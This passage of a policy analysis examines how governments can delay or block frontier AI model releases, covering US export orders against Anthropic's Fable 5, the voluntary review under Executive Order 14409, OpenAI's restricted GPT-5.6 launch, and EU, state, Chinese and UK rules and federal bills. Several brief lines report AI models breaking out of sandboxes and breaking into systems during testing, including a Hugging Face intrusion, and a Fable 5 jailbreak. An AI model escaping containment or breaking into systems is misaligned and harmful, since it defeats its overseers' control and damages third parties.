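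The designation stops the Pentagon from using Claude and lets it bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. It does not apply to the rest of the federal government or to private customers, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public three months after receiving it. Procurement powers therefore cannot stop a release, although the loss of government business may influence a company's decisions. The Pentagon used them to penalise Anthropic for restricting its models too much, whereas Commerce's later order in June penalised the company for not restricting one of them enough.

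### Are weights, code and answers protected speech?

A developer could also challenge an order under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The best-known precedent is *Bernstein v. United States*. Export rules required Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program he had written. A district court ruled in 1996 that the code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for Bernstein, and criticised the rules for giving officials too much discretion and applicants too few procedural protections. But the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before there was a final decision, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding.

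In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) apply this history to a licensing system for AI models. They think courts would probably protect the algorithms that people write to train and run models, because engineers read and discuss them. They consider weights less likely to be protected, because people don't exchange ideas by discussing billions of individual numbers, and the numbers mainly instruct a machine. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and say that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*. This overstates the ruling, which left the question open because the case concerned source code, though the comparison between weights and object code may still be right.

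A model's answers are a harder case. Mark and Scher doubt that a model has speech rights, but they think courts would probably protect text that a person produces with it. People also have a right to receive speech. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has pointed out that this right covers the words of foreign propagandists and of the dead, because the listener benefits.

Opponents of licensing can use this to attack the distinction between weights and answers. They argue that a language model's function is to produce expression, so the government cannot ban the model without restricting speech. This argument is strong against an order that takes a popular model away from everyone, but weaker against one that blocks only hacking requests. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh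 the government's reasons for regulating it. Courts would be more likely to uphold a ban aimed at a model's ability to break into computers than one aimed at its opinions.

### Permission in advance

Forbidding particular speech in advance, or making someone get permission before speaking, is called a prior restraint. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and Mark and Scher say the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to justify one. They think a secrecy regime for AI research would face this test.

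They expect courts to treat a licensing system for models more leniently if it has enough procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and justify any refusal, and required that a court be able to review the decision promptly. The June directive had none of these safeguards. If judges regarded access to a model as speech, they might reject that order but accept a licensing law that gave officials much the same power with deadlines and a right of appeal.

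Developers could also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could license AI models. The objection would be stronger against a general system of "is informed" letters for all new models than against one letter about one company. The government would reply that ECRA is deliberately broad and that judges should be careful in matters of national security. The D.C. Circuit's decision on the supply-chain designation suggests that some judges would be receptive to these arguments.

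### Speed and secrecy without safeguards

Emergency powers are attractive because officials can use them immediately. Mark and Scher support licensing but warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. An "is informed" letter needs no new law or public consultation, and it can stay secret, which protects any intelligence behind it. The Fable 5 letter became public only when Bloomberg published it four days later.

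The same features make mistakes hard to correct. Lutnick published no criteria for the June order, although the Atlantic Council notes that BIS often explains its restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also publish a temporary control based on technical characteristics, so that every developer would know what concerns the government. Existing law allows this, so the lack of criteria was partly a choice.

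Anthropic had no right to a hearing before the order took effect, and the exemption in ECRA removed the usual way to challenge the evidence in court afterwards. The order also had no end date, and ECRA does not require BIS to reconsider a letter after any fixed period. Even an emergency under IEEPA lapses after a year unless the president renews it, though presidents often do.

At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. When one of Meeks's colleagues asked about rulemaking, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order.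 Developers have to consider that BIS might send another letter, even if it never does.

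## How voluntary is the US government's review of models before release?

The voluntary process that Kessler mentioned comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the directive against Fable 5. It lets developers offer their most powerful models to the government for early testing, and expressly does not require them to ask for permission. Within a month, officials asked OpenAI to hold back a model it was about to release widely, and OpenAI agreed. Critics on the left and the right now say the process is effectively a licensing system, which the White House denies.

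### What the order asks for

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which covers releases, gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and design a framework for developers to volunteer their models for review.

The director of the NSA decides how well a model must do on those tests to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and other officials. Under the framework, a developer can:

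- ask the government whether a model it is still developing counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. It also measures abilities rather than safeguards, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, would presumably both count. Keeping the tests secret makes them harder to game, but a developer then has to ask whether its next model is covered, because it can't work that out from public documents.

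The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reported shortly before the signing that an earlier draft had a longer period, though a White House spokesperson dismissed such reports as speculation. The final period may not be much shorter in practice. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months before it put Fable 5 on sale, so a 30-day review before that announcement would have started about 90 days before the public launch.

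The order does not specify what happens if a model does badly in the tests. It sets no standard for a model to pass and gives no agency the power to delay a release. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

That clause protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only how officials can interpret section 3. Another section preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including Commerce's power over exports. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so if officials pressed a developer to delay a model, the developer could not sue them for breaking the promise of no licensing.

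The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the process could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the problem. According to the same paper, agencies are expected to examine models for offensive as well as defensive uses. On 5 June Trump also signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The government is therefore likely to use the models it reviews, and has reasons to want early access that have little to do with protecting the public.

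### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

The agencies were still designing the framework when the administration asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners, and that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology policy office.

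OpenAI's public announcement two days later was milder. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes it as saying that OpenAI had shared the partners' participation with the government, which is a smaller concession than letting officials approve each partner. Altman's remarks to staff are probably the better guide, since OpenAI had little to gain from exaggerating the government's role to its own employees.

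Altman publicly called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The request therefore changed what the company did, but such an effect is harder to show for later models. According to Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process should become the "long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to reach wider access. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reported that the company had agreed to give the government a preview of its latest models.

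On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress treats this as formal government approval of a public release. That interpretation relies heavily on a journalist's phrase, and the White House says it does not approve releases. But OpenAI had said it was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could, which suggests it did not feel free to set the date alone.

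If so, the administration went further than its own order. Section 3 lets officials see a model before the partners do and help choose those partners, but it gives officials no role in deciding how long everyone else must wait.

### Who chooses the trusted partners?

CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (17 July 2026) reported, based on two people familiar with the matter, that officials had begun to decide which companies and organisations could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen the members of Daybreak.

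Part of CNBC's report concerned Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, which the White House had launched that week. The executive order had asked for such a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for flaws and get patches distributed, but gave it no part in choosing who could use a model. One of CNBC's sources said Gold Eagle would nevertheless put the White House in charge of approving companies for access.

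A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, calling all testing and meetings voluntary and saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with events three weeks earlier, when Altman told his staff that officials would approve customers one at a time, and Commerce cleared Mythos 5 for a list of named institutions that the department could change at will.

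The evidence that this had become a general practice is much weaker. CNBC cites a single anonymous person for the claim that future rollouts would need explicit approval for each partner. Quartz (2026) and The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* both relied on CNBC, so they do not confirm the claim independently. The Next Web also wrote that the companies' partner lists "now require government approval", although CNBC's source was describing future rollouts.

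### A finished framework that nobody outside can read

The White House's framework for reviewing frontier models was supposed to settle how the review would work, what would count as a frontier model, and whether the process was truly voluntary. These questions were still open in late July, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. A few days later, an official said the framework was final, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had met its deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using it.

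The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) found the same in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October, and there is no sign that the White House has released it since. Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters particularly to Britain because the UK AI Security Institute tests American models before release.

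The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret, since they may show attackers what to look for. But officials could publish the review procedure without revealing any test questions. This could include how long a review takes, who makes the decision, how much of the results a developer may see, how it can reply, and whether anything happens to a developer that declines to take part.

### What the government did in the autumn releases

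OpenAI and Anthropic released several powerful models after the framework was finished, and these are better evidence of how it works than GPT-5.6 is. The public evidence is incomplete, but it does not show officials controlling each launch.

Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI was giving the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of "alpha testers", which included the US government. OpenAI declined to name the other organisations. It is unclear whether officials got the model before the other testers, as the executive order provides, or helped to choose those testers. But OpenAI said it would widen access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration", a condition that OpenAI itself judges. It also attributed the delays before the release to its own work on safeguards, and did not present the restrictions as a government request, as it had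 done with those on GPT-5.6.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Like their predecessors, they are a single model with different safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5.2 available to all users immediately and invited organisations to apply for access to Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names three outside testers before release, none of them part of the US government: the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR. American officials may still have examined the model, because Anthropic had promised in June to give them earlier access.

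The way Anthropic distributes Mythos 5.2 is better evidence. Organisations apply to the company's own verification programmes, and Claude Enterprise customers can use the model through a code-scanning product without joining the cybersecurity programme. This doesn't fit well with the July report that officials would approve every partner. Officials might have approved Anthropic's vetting rules instead of individual names, or dropped the idea.

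On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in both its paid products and its API (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The system card, quoted by thezvi, describes Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as the most capable models OpenAI had released for cybersecurity tasks. In June officials had wanted the weaker GPT-5.6 to start with a short list of partners, but Astra reached paying customers without a public preview of that kind.

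Better safeguards could explain the difference, or officials could have become less worried as the government improved its own defences. Officials may also have reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI announced it and settled any disagreement with the company in private. Under a secret framework, outsiders cannot tell whether a company needed no permission or had already obtained it.

Even less is clear about Google's Gemini 4 Argon. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Officials therefore had a way to examine Google's new model, but the agreement does not show that they tested it or influenced its release.

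### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration added a second voluntary arrangement on 29 September, this one on how companies run themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point White House accord that centres on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Duball took the accord as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

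To follow it up, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and he and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord. The members also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. According to a White House account, they did not discuss new laws or rules.

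The leaders nevertheless told AI companies that slow notification of incidents and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", but did not explain what they would do about it. One vice chair, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. In June officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive, so a regular channel would probably be an improvement. It could also make developers less candid, since reporting a jailbreak would give officials the kind of information that led to the Fable 5 order.

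On 3 December members of the task force met the signatories and agreed on dates for parts of the accord, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that keep models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways |
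| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These deadlines address a gap in the executive order and do not concern permission to release a model. The order covers models that a developer is preparing to give to partners, whereas the July break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, when controls on what a model can reach might have helped. But each company hires its own auditor, and the announced terms include no penalty for missing a date. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", and nobody can enforce it in court.

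### Is this licensing in all but name?

No written rule requires a developer to get a permit before releasing a model, so the dispute is about whether the government acts as if a permit were required.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on 26 June, the day GPT-5.6 went to selected partners. The essay argues that the executive order claimed to set up voluntary testing but created an involuntary system of preapproval, and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion in August. It concedes that no single step creates a licensing system but argues that the steps together do, because the administration now sets the standards, decides who gets early access and controls the date of public release.

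How voluntary the review is depends heavily on what happens to a company that declines. The executive order lists no penalty, and no developer seems to have openly refused a review or a staged launch since GPT-5.6. The nearest example is Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable 5, which led to the June order. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had told officials about the model in advance and was already selling it. The episode shows that resisting officials can be very expensive, but not what would happen to a developer that skipped the review.

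More direct evidence came in July, when Kessler mentioned the tools BIS has for companies that don't follow the voluntary process. A developer's lawyers would have to treat that remark as a threat. It also undermines the White House official's statement, also in July, that everything is up to the companies.

The administration can reply that companies were cooperating before anyone threatened them. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements giving the Commerce Department access to their major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs a month before the Fable 5 order. This is a good reason not to treat every test as coerced. But Axios reported in May that the companies saw partnership partly as a way to avoid "more draconian steps", so fear of something worse was already one of their motives.

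Companies may also gain from the arrangement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out in an analysis of the order that industries often accept voluntary regulation out of self-interest, and suggests looking at how the order gives both industry and the White House more power. A developer might well prefer to choose early partners with officials, who would then share the blame if a partner misused the model. The public also benefits if the government finds a serious danger before thousands of customers have access.

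*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports stronger oversight and sees promise in the same features of the order that worry critics. It accepts that section 3(c) rules out an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines. But it says the order also creates a government test for when a model has become dangerous, which a workable mandatory system would need. It considers this a stronger basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order.

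"De facto licensing" describes the GPT-5.6 release fairly well. OpenAI wanted to launch, but officials asked it to wait. They approved the first customers, according to Altman, and OpenAI launched the model broadly once officials were satisfied. On the public evidence, the term fits the autumn releases much less well. Since August, the arrangement has looked more like consultation, though the government could still use export controls against a company that does not cooperate.

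For developers, this can be worse than a real licence, which would normally come with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. A licence would also give its holder some security, whereas after the Fable 5 order, a developer that passes the present process has little assurance that the result will last. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* called this approach a "shadow AI policy", in which the White House shapes the industry case by case without spelling out the rules.

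The lack of rules also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines officials choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. He also imagines them holding back one company's model while letting through one from a rival company in which the president's family had invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened. The known differences in treatment have other possible explanations. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) notes that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos the day Astra's release began, but that ban grew out of the earlier contract dispute with Anthropic.

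To find out whether officials treat the two companies alike, someone outside the administration would need to see the NSA's threshold, the results for each model and the requests that followed. Congress could examine these in a classified session. By August, several senators had written to the administration asking for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. The center wants hearings on the Fable 5 controls and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6.

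## Which laws let a regulator stop a release?

In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, take a frontier model off the market. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. In China, a company needs official clearance before it can offer a generative AI service to the public. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but neither state requires them to ask permission to release a model. Members of Congress have proposed several stricter laws, but none has passed.

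### What the EU asks of developers

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add other models. Training computation is easy to count, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

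Developers of these models don't need a licence. They must test each model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and assess and reduce systemic risks from its "development, the placing on the market, or the use" (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice under which they send the Commission a safety report before putting a new model on the market. The Commission therefore usually hears about a release in advance, but the developer can release the model without waiting for an answer.

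### From a request to a withdrawal

The Commission works through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. It has four main powers:

1. It can request documents and information, giving its reasons and a deadline.
2. It can evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.
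3. It can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer.

An evaluation could go much deeper than the tests outsiders usually run at a company's invitation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the European Commission demand the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot see which tests the evaluators run. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert who is not independent.

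According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission can have a model withdrawn if this is "necessary and appropriate", the general condition for any measure. It can demand that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has also raised "serious and substantiated concern". A court would probably still expect good evidence for a withdrawal, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

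The Act calls all these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one, as Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* shows. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*. A company with annual sales of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

The regulation lets the Commission order a developer to keep a model off the market even before opening formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act. The Commission must also find that the developer appears, at first sight, to have infringed the Act. It therefore could not block a dangerous model this way if the developer had met all its duties. But the duty to reduce systemic risk is so broad that a serious jailbreak might itself suggest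 an infringement.

Nobody has tested this emergency power in court. The Commission put it in a regulation based on two articles of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. A developer could argue that a power to halt sales goes beyond such arrangements, and that the EU's legislators should have put it in the Act itself.

### Hearings and appeals in the EU

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer receives the documents mentioned in those findings, with confidential passages removed. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, except for the Commission's own confidential and internal papers. The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but each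 investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of about ten years.

The Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The court can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. An appeal does not automatically suspend a decision, so a developer that wanted to keep selling its model during the appeal would have to ask the court to suspend the decision.

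These rules would have helped Anthropic in a dispute like the one over Claude Fable 5. A Commission decision must give reasons, so the company would have learned which duty it was accused of breaking. It could then have challenged the evidence in court, though it might have lost access to the European market first.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about security, independent evaluations and how models are monitored after launch. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

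In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the break-ins their models had carried out during testing, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

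In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". The Commission does not appear to have ordered any developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

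A formal case might begin with an argument about whether the Act applies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disagreed about how far it reaches. The Act exempts research activities, but according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission can answer that the duty to reduce risks explicitly covers development. OpenAI has a good reply if an internal research model did play the main part in the Hugging Face break-in, because the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and OpenAI never meant to sell that model.

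### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models against them, chooses safeguards and uses outside evaluators. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release, but no official has to approve either document.

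SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes some voluntary promises enforceable. If OpenAI ignored its published commitment to halt development of a model at the Critical level, for example, the state could take it to court. But the developer still chooses what to promise, and it can weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does little about the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks.

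New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers, but they will not need its permission to release a model. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also regulates developers through their safety frameworks.

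Legislators in both California and New York had tried to go further. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended text dropped the ban.

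California's SB 1047 contained a similar ban in 2024. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and it would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by size. That flaw matters less in a disclosure law, because the developer of a harmless large model has to do some extra paperwork but can still release it.

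Under either ban, the developer would have judged the risk first, without needing a license, and the state would have had to persuade a court that the developer was wrong. No single official would have made the decision, but a court might well not have heard the case until after the release.

### China's checks before launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before launching a public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rule covers most chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can withhold the registration number, so the filing works much like a licence. Regulators can also order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules, and can have foreign services blocked.

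A 2024 technical document, since used as the basis of a national standard, gives unusually precise criteria. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

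A Chinese company can therefore find out in advance the criteria its model has to meet, which no American developer could do under the Fable 5 directive. But these criteria mostly concern the content a chatbot produces for the public, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they don't stop the company from using a dangerous model internally.

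### Britain tests without a veto

Britain has no law that lets an official block the release of a frontier model. The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and can only report what it finds. It tested Fable 5 before its launch, but Anthropic still made the decision to release it.

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by autumn 2026 its government had not introduced a bill. When access is voluntary, companies may show more to an institute that cannot punish them, but they can also withdraw their cooperation at any time, perhaps when they have the most to hide.

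### Two federal bills

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would make government testing compulsory. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a classified programme to test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its tests would use attacks at least as strong as the jailbreaks it expected in the real world. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release its system, even as open weights, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it released the system anyway.

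Under the bill, a developer that had cooperated fully with testing could release its model whatever the results. The department would send the developer a report on the risks it found and could recommend ways to contain them. Hawley and Blumenthal present the programme as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements.

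As of June 2026, Congress had taken no action on the bill since referring it to committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Senator Marsha Blackburn included a part with the same headings as the bill in a much broader Senate draft. The Congressional Research Service lists another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.

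The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Developers would not need a permit for each model. Large developers would have to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year, and the largest would also need an assessment from a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

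The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The published evidence about the Fable 5 jailbreak falls well short of that. But the secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without a full technical assessment. It would work as follows:

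- The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent.
- The order states what would have to change for the secretary to lift it.
- The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, disclose all the information behind the order and show that the evidence supports it.
- The order expires after 45 days at most, unless the secretary replaces it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days and needs a new finding for each renewal.

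The June directive offered almost none of this. But a developer under the FRONTIER Act could wait longer for the result of its hearing than the 18 days it took for Fable 5 to come back. Courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it. The federal district court in Washington could then set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. An official could therefore still keep a model offline for several weeks on weak evidence, but would have to defend that evidence within the department.

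The bill also deals with part of the baseline problem in judging marginal risk. It excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model" (roughly, a general-purpose model). A developer apparently could not use this exclusion by showing that a rival's model gives the same dangerous answer. That would make it harder for successive releases to raise the danger in small steps. It would also have weakened Anthropic's main argument in June, although other parts of the definition might still have allowed it.

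The table compares these laws and bills.

| | Who sets the threshold? | Who tests? | Who can stop a release? | How fast? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer, subject to the Commission | Developer; the AI Office or its experts if needed | European Commission | Immediately in an emergency; otherwise no fixed timetable | Court of Justice |
| California SB 53 | Developer | Developer and evaluators it chooses | No official | Not applicable | Not applicable |
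| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developer | Developer and evaluators it chooses | No official | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| China's Interim Measures | Government standard | Provider, then regulators | Cyberspace Administration | Before launch; no deadline for a decision in the measures | No special procedure in the measures |
| United Kingdom | Developer | Developer; UK AISI by agreement | No official | Not applicable | Not applicable |
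| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Nobody; there is no pass mark | Energy Department | Automatic ban if the developer refuses to take part | Before release | No special procedure in the bill |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Congress, for emergency orders | Developer, auditors and licensed verifiers | Commerce secretary | As soon as the developer receives the order | Hearing, then the federal court in Washington |

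### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January 2027, when any bill that has not become law lapses and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

The FRONTIER Act is likely to return in a stricter form. Trahan has been rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Politico, as summarised by Lau and colleagues. The new version would override only weaker state laws. It would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

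Other members of Congress want to stop certain models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill against models that can improve themselves without human help, which would apply until federal safeguards were in place. The narrower AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown only after a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents, so it would not prevent the initial release.

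Any of these bills would need Republican votes, because most legislation needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. President Trump could veto a bill that passed, and in September he dismissed the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If every member voted, the Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

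## Who is better placed to judge, the developer or the government?

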